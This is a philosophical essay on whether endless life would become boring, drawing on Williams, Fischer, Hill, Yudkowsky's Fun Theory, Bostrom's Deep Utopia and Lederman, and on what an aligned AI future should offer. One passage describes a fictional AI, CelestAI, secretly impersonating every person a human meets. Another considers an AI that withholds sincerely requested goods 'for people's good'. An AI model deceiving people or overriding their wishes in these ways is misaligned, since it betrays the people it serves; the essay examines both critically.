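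Ribeiro's numbers are less decisive than they look, because nobody has to enjoy a billion years at once. The listener only has to find the next performance of the Bach worth hearing, after a gap and with whatever they still remember of earlier ones. The breakfast is a bigger problem for Fischer, because a pleasure can be repeatable and still be too slight to live for. He needs some repeatable pleasures that are also categorical desires, and friendship is a much better candidate than fog.

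*Eternity, Boredom, and One's Part-Whole-Reality Conception*, a paper on what keeps boredom away in ordinary lives, accepts Fischer's repeatable pleasures but finds his account incomplete. Fischer makes avoiding boredom sound like a technical matter of choosing the right pleasures and scheduling them well. People with severe depression know what they used to enjoy but no longer enjoy it. During a depressive episode, the writer Andrew Solomon deliberately arranged parties, time with friends and sex, and got no pleasure from any of them.

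The paper therefore adds three conditions. A person needs healthy brain chemistry, no needlessly bleak beliefs about themselves, and some idea of their place in the whole of reality. Religion can supply that idea, but so can a philosophy like that of Albert Camus, who told people to face a meaningless world and live in defiance of it. A study by Douglas MacDonald and Daniel Holland gives the third condition some support. They found that a sense of meaning and inner strength was the best predictor of how prone people were to boredom, and that people with more of it were less prone.

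That is a correlation among people with ordinary lifespans, and boredom may just as easily cause a loss of purpose as result from one. The three conditions can also fail, and over an endless life even an unlikely failure would probably happen eventually. An immortal would need to be able to recover from depression, since nobody could count on avoiding it forever.

Thaddeus Metz questions whether boredom would matter as much as Williams thought. He argues that if Mother Teresa had been bored by every moment of her work with the poor, her life would still have had meaning because she helped so many people, and she would have had a reason to continue it. This is a good objection to the idea that bored people have nothing to live for, but it applies less well to a perfect world, where few people would need such help.

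### Can anyone know in advance?

Gorman, in *Taking Stock of the Risks of Life Without Death*, takes a position between Williams and his critics. Someone who watches *The Wizard of Oz* five times in a row will be bored, but the boredom is a kind of illusion, because the film still has plenty to offer and their interest will return after a few months' rest. By the hundredth viewing, they may have exhausted everything in it that they could care about. Gorman calls this insurmountable boredom, and thinks an immortal risks feeling it about life as a whole. Pleasant meals would not cure it, since people get bored for lack of things that seem interesting and worthwhile, even in the middle of pleasures. Geana's players behaved much like this when they gave up money to leave the easiest games.

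On this view, the number of pursuits in the world matters less than the number a particular person could come to care about. Gorman compares the pursuits a person could care about to a personal library, and gives the example of someone who wants to love opera for a grandmother's sake but never manages to. Even a single pursuit might be endless. A painter who always wants to outdo their previous best can never finish, and might use different techniques and subjects each time. But nobody can tell from a few decades of painting whether they would still care about it after a million years. In an earlier article, Gorman concluded that some people with unusual psychological features might enjoy immortality, but that no one has good reason to bet on being one of them.

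Ordinary risk calculations do not help much with the bet. If an eternity of boredom is infinitely bad, even a 3% chance of it has an expected value of minus infinity, and if an eternity of interest is infinitely good, a 97% chance of it has an expected value of plus infinity. Pereira and Timmerman add that refusing is also a gamble, because one might miss an infinite good.

Much of the danger comes from imagining a choice that nobody can take back. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin distinguish true immortality, in which death is impossible, from medical immortality, in which people no longer die of natural causes but still can die. Technology would provide the medical kind, so people would only have to decide whether to go on living for the time being. They would not have to decide now about the millionth year, and by then they would know much more about themselves. Gorman's warning applies fully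 to believers in an afterlife that no one can leave.

### The forgetful goldfish

Forgetting may be the simplest cure for boredom. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel cites a Neil Gaiman story in which a man says that goldfish remember only the last thirty seconds, so their small pool and old companions always seem new to them. Schwitzgebel argues that anyone who imagines living forever as a human being is already imagining something like this, because a brain of about eighty billion neurons can hold only so much, and over an endless life a person would forget almost everything. He thinks they could still keep their personality and a few core memories, and so remain the same person.

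Christopher Belshaw similarly argues that a twentieth performance of *Hamlet* would bore him only because he remembered the other nineteen in some detail.

Many people recoil from this solution. Roy Perrett called such a life "nauseating", because someone who keeps forgetting their progress towards a goal will either never reach it or have reached it infinitely many times already. Gorman imagines a therapist who tells a patient that life can become enjoyable again only with a pill that erases the memory of having enjoyed it before. Someone who would find it futile to relearn chess on those terms might feel the same about an eternity of forgetting. A stronger pill could also erase the memory of having forgotten, but they would lose so much of their past that it is unclear whether the person enjoying the chess would still be them. People also tend to remember what interested them most, which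 is what an immortal would need to forget.

Forgetting harms some pursuits more than others. Someone who listens to Bach for pleasure loses little by forgetting the last performance, but understanding mathematics or staying married requires remembering the past, because those commitments consist partly in building on it. Forgetting protects Fischer's repeatable pleasures well but destroys most of what Yudkowsky wanted, which was a life of cumulative growth.

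### Activity and rest in Heaven

A reader of *31 Laws of Fun* complained that Yudkowsky had not done justice to theologians, who have thought about endless life for much longer than philosophers of technology have. The reader, an agnostic who had spent two years at a fundamentalist Bible college, recalled that the Bible's only substantial description of Heaven is in the last two chapters of Revelation, where God wipes away every tear and there is no more death or pain. Nearly all theologians take the golden city there as a symbol, with the gold standing for the purity of its people. The hymns come earlier, in chapter 15, during the apocalypse, and nothing in the text suggests that anyone will sing them forever.

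Someone answered that Yudkowsky was criticizing Heaven as Christians today imagine it, regardless of what Revelation says. That is a reasonable defence of his remarks about popular belief, but the serious versions of Heaven are a better test of whether an endless life could be good.

The dynamic view of Heaven goes back to Gregory of Nyssa, a fourth-century Christian bishop who taught that the soul strives towards God without end. Its modern supporters, such as Eric Silverman, say that God is infinite, so there is always more of him to know and enjoy. This is close to Yudkowsky's picture of growing minds, with God in place of Fun Space.

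Jonathan Hill of the University of Exeter objects in *In Defence of Inactivity* that being infinite does not make a task interesting. Painting a wall does not become more worthwhile if the wall goes on forever, and nobody would want to spend eternity listing the numbers. Hill asks what the blessed would be learning about God, whom theologians have traditionally regarded as perfectly simple, and says no one has given a satisfactory answer. Yudkowsky faces the same challenge, though he did try to say what there would be to learn, using his Busy Beaver analogy.

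Hill prefers the static version, in which the blessed rest. He thinks Williams and most of Williams's critics assume, without saying so, that people become bored unless something keeps them interested. Similarly, Aristotle thought that moving objects stop unless something keeps pushing them. Williams showed that categorical desires are enough to make a person want to live. He then assumed that people without them would want to die, which doesn't follow.

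According to Hill, people become bored when their situation does not match their deeper desires and they see no way of bringing the two closer. A political protester is unhappy with the world but not bored, because they can do something about it. Some desires can continue even while they are satisfied. Someone who wants to win the lottery stops wanting to once they have won, while someone who wants to remain a millionaire keeps wanting this, and stays satisfied, as long as the money lasts. Hill calls a person who has only desires of this second kind serene. As long as nothing relevant changes, a serene person cannot be bored, even with nothing to do.

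The argument works, given that account of boredom, but it works equally well for a man whose only desire is to stare at a wall. Hill concedes this and says that solving the problem of boredom is not the same as describing Heaven. He takes his description from a Christian tradition in which believers spend their lives reducing their other desires and strengthening their desire for God. If they reach his presence, all they want is to stay there. Hill replies to those who find eternal rest repellent that endless activity sounds exhausting, and that anyone who believes God could stop people getting tired has no reason to doubt that he could stop them getting bored.

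This Heaven meets Williams's second requirement very well for a monk who has practised stillness for fifty years, because it fulfils what he already wants. It offers much less to a person who loves arguments, gardening and their grandchildren. Such a person could become serene only by giving up most of what they now care about, and might reasonably see that as a religious version of McMahan's cure.

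### Editing boredom away

If God could make people serene, engineers who understood the brain well enough might be able to do it too. One of Yudkowsky's readers expected that by the time anyone had experienced enough to find everything boring, people would be able to get rid of the emotion of boredom.

Yudkowsky opposed removing the capacity for boredom, which he listed among the most important human qualities at the start of *In Praise of Boredom*. He described the novelty that people should seek as "something with a learnable element not yet covered by previous insights". Bored people who lose only the capacity for boredom still have nothing to learn, and they no longer have a motive to look for it. In his digest, he advises people to try changing their surroundings before their minds, and then to prefer small changes to large ones, partly because nobody can imagine the results of a large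 one.

A commenter on LessWrong took the opposite view and said they would ask an aligned AI to reconfigure their brain so that they did not feel bored, rather than try to rebuild the universe to suit a "monkey brain". They felt lucky to have this preference, and expected to feel far more good and unfamiliar emotions than people who insist on eating real hamburgers and reading jokes they haven't read before. They also complained that Yudkowsky writes as if people must value science or video games and could not just value the pleasure they get from them.

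Yudkowsky and the commenter disagree about terminal values, the things people want for their own sake. The commenter thinks a good life consists of good experiences and activities are ways of getting them, so boredom is a defect in how our minds work. Yudkowsky thinks learning, making things and caring about other people are part of what is good, and that pleasure unconnected to any of them loses much of its value.

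Orgasmium, matter arranged to feel as much pleasure as possible and do nothing else, is the extreme case. It would never be bored, but it would also never learn anything or love anyone. Someone who values only the amount of pleasure has no reason to object to it. The commenter, who hoped for a variety of emotions, could object, but would then have to explain why variety matters to a mind that cannot get bored.

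Another reader of *31 Laws of Fun* proposed a simpler afterlife, in which the saved and the damned go into the same fiery pit, but the saved have their brains altered to enjoy it. If only experience counts, the saved have nothing to complain about. Most people will feel that something has gone badly wrong for the saved, which is some evidence that people care about what is really happening to them as well as how it feels. This evidence isn't conclusive, because someone who feels no such unease isn't making a logical error.

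Smaller edits are easier to defend. A violinist who loves Bach might ask never to tire of his music. That change would serve an aim the violinist already has, as Williams required of a future worth wanting. If an edit instead made the violinist equally happy with Bach, table legs or a blank wall, they would have no reason to choose Bach.

The commenter who wanted the edit later seemed less sure. In another discussion, they wrote that they could not enjoy life without being useful, having real influence and competing with other people. They added that a future in which machines took over every human skill seemed in many ways worse than sudden death. Other readers quoted the earlier remark and asked why the commenter could not simply change those needs as well.

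## What does this imply for a future made by an aligned AI?

Even a friendly AI could leave people with nothing useful to do, and Yudkowsky had that danger in mind early in the series. In "The Uses of Fun (Theory)", dated 2 January 2009 on LessWrong, he gave three reasons for working on the subject, including giving people a future they could hope for. He mentioned the roboticist Hans Moravec, who imagined superintelligent machines keeping humans as pets. Yudkowsky said it wasn't exactly Moravec's fault that this doesn't sound like utopia, because utopias are hard to construct.

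Yudkowsky also wanted a reply to people who say that a good God made this world. Believers often argue that hardship teaches responsibility and self-reliance. He answers that anyone who can describe a pleasanter world that also teaches self-reliance better has shown that nobody designed this one for that purpose. Losing both legs because someone else crashed into you does not look like part of such a design. A reader of his guide to the series replied that a paradise is better if people can do wrong, since obedience means nothing when nobody can disobey. That may explain why people can drive badly, but not why a moment's bad driving should leave a stranger without legs for life.

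The third reason concerns AI directly. Yudkowsky noticed that when people imagine a future without humans, they take away a few obviously human traits, such as liking peanut butter, but still picture minds that enjoy beauty, take pleasure in finishing a task and get bored with repetition. These traits feel universal because everyone we know has them. Yudkowsky thought an AI with randomly chosen goals would almost certainly have none of them, and he hoped that examining a worthwhile life in detail would show people how much they were taking for granted.

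### Would an AI get bored?

Boredom is a hard case for Yudkowsky because there is a decent argument that any intelligent machine would have it. An agent that never tries anything new will miss better ways of getting what it wants. Boredom helped our ancestors find those better ways, so it ought to help an AI too.

In *In Praise of Boredom*, Yudkowsky accepts that every agent must divide its effort between exploring (looking for better methods) and exploiting (using the best method found so far), but he denies that it needs boredom to do this. His example is a paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It would begin by thinking hard about how to make paperclips and harvest material from stars. As its discoveries became smaller, it would think less and manufacture more. Eventually it would repeat the best known method over and over without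 getting bored.

Suppose, for example, that a factory has 1,000 days left to run and makes 100 paperclips a day, but makes none on a day spent on research. If the first day of research would raise output by one paperclip a day, the factory loses 100 paperclips that day and gains 999 over the rest of its run. If it would raise output by only a tenth of a paperclip a day, the gain is slightly less than the 100 lost, so the factory should keep producing instead. A longer future justifies more research, but the research still stops when there is nothing useful left to find.

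Humans want novelty for its own sake, so they keep exploring after it stops being useful. Evolution made exploring enjoyable because it was useful, and people still enjoy it when it isn't, just as they enjoy sex while using birth control.

Yudkowsky suggested in *Complex Novelty* that deep ideas might never run out. Even if they don't, a paperclip maximizer could sensibly stop looking for new ones long before a mathematician would want to. It cares only about ideas that lead to more paperclips, and the available matter and energy limit how many paperclips any idea can add.

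Yudkowsky still holds this view, and restates it with Nate Soares in *Curiosity Isn’t Convergent*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that a machine could estimate how valuable information is likely to be instead of relying on curiosity. It could also learn which oddities tend to be worth investigating, and so check a strange squawking every time but a discoloured patch of ground only when doing so takes little effort. Such a machine would have no reason to want discovery to feel delightful as well. They compare this to offering a human a pill that makes opening car doors delightful, which would not make anyone better at buying groceries.

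Their example for boredom is a superintelligence that wants to eat tasty cheesecake and has a billion galaxies to make it from. It might spend a million years and one galaxy, a billionth of its resources, trying every plausible recipe once. It would then turn all the other galaxies into the winning cheesecake and eat that until the end of time.

Yudkowsky and Soares allow that a language model might come to want some useful habits for their own sake, as humans did. They think bare calculation is more likely in a superintelligence, and they are more confident that it would not care about the specifically human kind of curiosity.

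Tim Tyler, a persistent critic in Yudkowsky's comment sections, thought this dismissed useful boredom too quickly. He pointed out that programs that pursue goals often get stuck repeating themselves, and that any agent that has to do science and build spaceships will learn to avoid this. The gold-mining machine in his example would get bored with unprofitable research, though never with digging holes. He thought the paperclip maximizer stops exploring only because Yudkowsky chose an example in which the search comes to an end.

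Yudkowsky replied in an interview that ideal agents would share a kind of boredom, which is the best solution to the explore-exploit problem. He said this solution leads to a future humans would find boring and worthless. Tyler complained that Yudkowsky asserted this with little argument.

They agree that an AI would explore for as long as exploring was useful. Tyler may be right that this would take a very long time, since filling a galaxy raises many new problems. But his gold-mining machine supports Yudkowsky's point, because it would dig the same hole forever if the hole kept yielding gold.

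Another reader raised a better objection, that Yudkowsky assumes a single AI with no rivals. Parrots and dogs suffer from monotony, while spiders and sea urchins seem not to, and the reader noticed that the animals that get bored mostly live long lives in changing conditions, where they have to keep learning. AIs that had to compete with one another could never stop learning either. This is a good reason to doubt that the future would be static, but a much weaker reason to think it would be good, because rivals have to learn whatever helps them win, and that need not include music, friendship or anything else that anybody enjoys.

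### One missing value

Yudkowsky drew the general conclusion in *Value is Fragile*, posted on 29 January 2009. He argued that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it inherit human morals in reliable detail. He illustrated how a small omission could ruin the future by imagining a mind that has nearly all human values but lacks boredom, and so spends the rest of time replaying "a single highly optimized experience".

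Leaving out other human values would be as bad. A mind that wanted the feelings people enjoy but did not care whether they were about anything real would feel that it had made a discovery or helped a friend without doing either. A mind that valued everything people value except conscious experience might make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them, though Yudkowsky was unsure whether such a mind is possible.

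The replayed experience reverses the boring-heaven problem, because nobody in that universe is bored. It is dull only by the standards of someone outside it, who may not exist.

Yudkowsky's claim that such a universe is nearly worthless assumes that a trillion copies of one wonderful hour are worth little more than a single copy. Many people will agree with this assumption, but he does not derive it from anything more basic. A more cautious view is that the repetition wastes most of what the universe could have been. Even on that view, an AI that left out boredom would have made a catastrophic mistake.

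### Rules for a better world

If Yudkowsky is right, an aligned AI would have to care about much more than comfort. His *31 Laws of Fun* opens with the warnings about good news and dutiful pleasures, then describes what a better world should contain. The list is far too loose to program into a machine, but several laws deal with what a very powerful AI should and should not do for people.

One implication is that an aligned AI should remove drudgery and keep challenge. In *High Challenge*, Yudkowsky extends the familiar prediction that machines will do all the work and people will play computer games. Parts of the games are hard, so programs help with those too, until everyone is staring at a screen that says "YOU WIN". He would rather remove bad work to make room for better work.

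Yudkowsky does not want to preserve problems for their own sake. He says that if you had spent twenty years looking for a cure for cancer and an alien offered you one for thirty dollars, you should take it. With cancer, only the result matters. A very long life also needs activities that are worth doing as well as finishing, and their difficulty has to be real. A race, for example, means something only if the other runners exist and nobody has arranged the result.

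Yudkowsky also wants people to direct their own lives and become more capable, using their own bodies and brains, and tools they understand how to build. He suggests a good world could run on stable rules that are the same for everyone, so that most of the benefit comes from choosing the rules well at the start and nobody has to manage individual lives. Such rules could make the penalties for mistakes more proportionate, so that touching a hot stove might still blister a finger, but glancing away for two seconds would not put anyone in a wheelchair.

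Far superior minds should stay out of human affairs. Yudkowsky complains that the gods in C. S. Lewis's Narnia books and Iain Banks's Culture novels make the human characters unimportant in their own stories, and he suspects real people would dislike this too. One remedy is to change people so that they don't mind being unnecessary. The other is to keep the gods from interfering, and he thinks it is probably possible to build powerful AIs that are neither conscious nor meddlesome. He prefers to change people's surroundings before altering their minds, which favours the second remedy.

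### An AI that grants every wish

Suppose an AI does all the world's work and gives people whatever they ask for. Consider how this would affect a woman who has always wanted to build a wooden boat.

Suppose an aligned AI has removed the drudgery from a woman's life. She has no job to get up for and no bills, and the AI has cured a disease that would have killed her. When she says she wants a boat, one appears on the beach. That is fine if she wanted to go sailing, but if she wanted to build the boat, the AI has taken away a challenge she wanted.

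She could ask for timber and tools instead, but every time a plank split, she would know that she could have the job finished just by asking. Yudkowsky warns that offering a way around a challenge makes the challenge feel less real, even to people who always refuse the offer. He also warns against surrounding people with huge temptations, because someone who lives for centuries would have to resist them every day.

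Her neighbours have wishes too, and two of them want to win the same regatta, so the AI has to choose the winner or refuse both. The more wishes it grants, the more its decisions determine what happens in people's lives and the less their own plans matter, which breaks the rule about self-direction. Under stable rules, the AI might instead keep the course safe and leave the result to the sailors.

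She is also overshadowed. However good her boat is, everyone on the beach can get a better one for free, and nobody needs hers. If she told the AI that this made her miserable, it could grant her wish to be happy most quickly by making her stop minding. Yudkowsky would have the AI change her surroundings first, perhaps by no longer handing out boats.

An AI that followed Yudkowsky's rules would do much less than it could. It would still provide food, medicine and protection from the worst accidents, but it would turn down many requests, including some sincere ones.

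### Objections to the rules

Refusing requests exposes a conflict in the list. Yudkowsky wants people to make their own destinies, but he also thinks extra options can harm them, so somebody has to decide which options to withhold. He partly answers this by proposing to put dangerous options behind locks so hard to open that anyone who could open them would probably understand the danger. That helps with a dangerous drug but not with the boat, which is harmful only because it is easy to get.

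Another conflict concerns sex and romance. Yudkowsky thinks that men don't match what women want, and vice versa, and he suggests slightly reducing the mismatch. This would seem to require altering minds, which his next law allows only after everything else has been tried. He knew that the laws were hard to satisfy together, and ended the list by leaving their "simultaneous solution" as an exercise for the reader.

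The rules may also reflect one man's taste. A reader of *In Praise of Boredom* contrasted people who can play the racing game Mario Kart thousands of times with people who need each new instalment of Final Fantasy, a series of long role-playing games. The reader thought giving the first group ever more complex games would waste energy, and suggested splitting resources equally so that people with simple tastes could make their share last longer.

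If each group had 1,000 units of energy and used one unit in the first year, players whose use stayed constant could continue for 1,000 years. Players whose use grew by 2% a year, the rate of improvement in Yudkowsky's calculation, would run out after about 154. An equal split seems fair to both groups, but it implies that an AI should not impose Yudkowsky's standard of novelty on everyone. Another reader said that even the society in *Brave New World*, Aldous Huxley's novel about people bred and drugged into contentment, seemed quite an improvement on our own.

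The most troubling objection is that a challenge may be false if an AI could remove it at any time. An AI could hide this from people. *Varieties of Doom* discusses a fictional AI called CelestAI, which plays the part of everyone a person meets. The post says people given a new social circle would probably forget that every friend in it was the AI in disguise. Hiding the truth might well remove the feeling of falseness, but it violates Yudkowsky's requirement that the other runners in a race be real.

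### Life when nobody's effort is needed

Nick Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) starts from the objection. Bostrom, a philosopher best known for warning about superintelligent AI, supposes that everything goes well and nobody's effort is needed for anything, a condition he calls post-instrumentality. Hammerton (2024), reviewing the book, explains that Bostrom considers losing paid jobs the relatively shallow part of the problem. In the deeper version, exercise and study are pointless too, because tiny robots can condition your body while you sleep and an AI can edit knowledge into your brain.

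Bostrom gave his reply in a Clearer Thinking interview, *The path to utopia* (2024). He starts with pleasure, which he thinks people dismiss too easily, then adds the contemplation of beauty and truth, and finally what he calls artificial purpose. Golfers want to get a ball into 18 holes using only a golf club, so carrying it there by hand would not count. People in utopia could likewise adopt goals that rule out asking the AI for help.

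Golf is good evidence against the worry about false challenge, since players know they could carry the ball to the hole and don't feel cheated. The woman on the beach could treat her boat the same way. But this works only when people care about how the thing is done. A doctor could not treat medicine as a sport and refuse to use the machine's cure, because the patient wants to get well.

Bostrom also worries less about repetition than Yudkowsky does. Scott Alexander quotes him in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* as saying that Shakespeare might stop yielding new insights after a few decades, while the 162,330th cup of tea may be as good as one from a century earlier. Peer had finished 162,329 table legs, so the number is presumably a joke about him. Tea is the kind of repeatable pleasure Fischer had in mind.

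Alexander finds Bostrom less convincing about people who want to make a real difference to someone else. Bostrom suggests that one person could pledge to be sad unless another climbs Everest, so that the climber has somebody to save. Alexander calls this gimmicky. Bostrom also suggests religious ritual and honouring the dead. For instance, if a grandmother wanted her descendants to remember her, a machine couldn't do that for them.

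Alexander even doubts that sport would survive. If scientists understood genes and training perfectly, a computer could predict exactly how much a weightlifter would lift in two years, and the winner would be whoever missed the fewest training sessions. That would remove much of the suspense, though someone who enjoys lifting for its own sake could carry on.

Alexander prefers an idea that Bostrom mentions only in passing, of zones where utopia does not apply. A climber who fell into a crevasse there would really die, and Alexander asks what should happen if the climber shouts that they have changed their mind. Yudkowsky's stable rules would make the whole world a milder version of such a zone, where people could fail but failure would rarely ruin them. Neither writer shows what daily life there would be like. Alexander wanted Bostrom to include stories set in his utopia, but was not sure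 he could write one himself.

Hammerton complains that Bostrom leaves the main question open. Bostrom accepts that people in his utopia would fail Metz's test for a meaningful life, because they could no longer add anything of value to the world. He replies that loving and appreciating what is good might be enough, and that great pleasure and beauty might make up for any meaning lost. But he does not say how to weigh pleasure and beauty against meaning, so readers cannot tell whether the gain would outweigh the loss.

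In his 2025 essay *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life*, first published on Scott Aaronson's blog, the philosopher Harvey Lederman asks what people would lose if machines made all the discoveries. He grew up admiring polar explorers. Robert Falcon Scott reached the South Pole a month after Roald Amundsen and was devastated to find Amundsen's flag there, because he could no longer be the first to see it. Lederman reasons that if machines get to every idea first, humans can no longer live lives devoted to discovery.

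Lederman used to think this would be an irreparable loss, but he now thinks that what matters about a discovery is its effects. Alexander Fleming saved a great many people by discovering penicillin, and his life would be no worse if it turned out that an alien had found the drug thousands of years earlier. Lederman still thinks that meeting other people's needs is good in itself, so the end of needed work would be a real loss. But he thinks love, art and freely chosen projects could more than make up for it, and he finds it narcissistic to regret the end of disease because it deprives you of the chance to be a hero.

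Yudkowsky still expects to grieve. He compares his feelings to those of old people in an Italian valley where dialects with words for every stage of preparing a chestnut are dying out. They miss the old life but don't want to return to a time when they could not be sure of a meal. People's dread of a future without work is therefore poor evidence that such a future would be worse.

Yudkowsky's account of novelty supports the hopeful side of Lederman's argument. An insight is new to anyone who hasn't had it, even if a machine had it first. One of Yudkowsky's 31 laws is that telling people truths they haven't yet worked out does not always help them. An AI could withhold its proofs unless somebody asked for them. That would preserve the pleasure of working things out, but it would not help Lederman much, since he was trained to produce knowledge and to value being first.

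The example of chess suggests that a culture can adjust to machines that outperform people. Lederman notes that chess is more popular than ever, over twenty years after a computer beat Garry Kasparov. One of his readers replied that computers have made the world championship less interesting by turning it into technical preparation.

Lederman also discusses Bostrom's suggestion that loving parents might give up raising their own children, because tired parents sometimes snap at a child and a robot never would. Yudkowsky's laws suggest that they shouldn't, since he thinks reducing people's need for one another makes their lives poorer. Lederman calls the question hard, but suspects that where the needs are small, the good of looking after each other may outweigh the benefit of a machine's better care.
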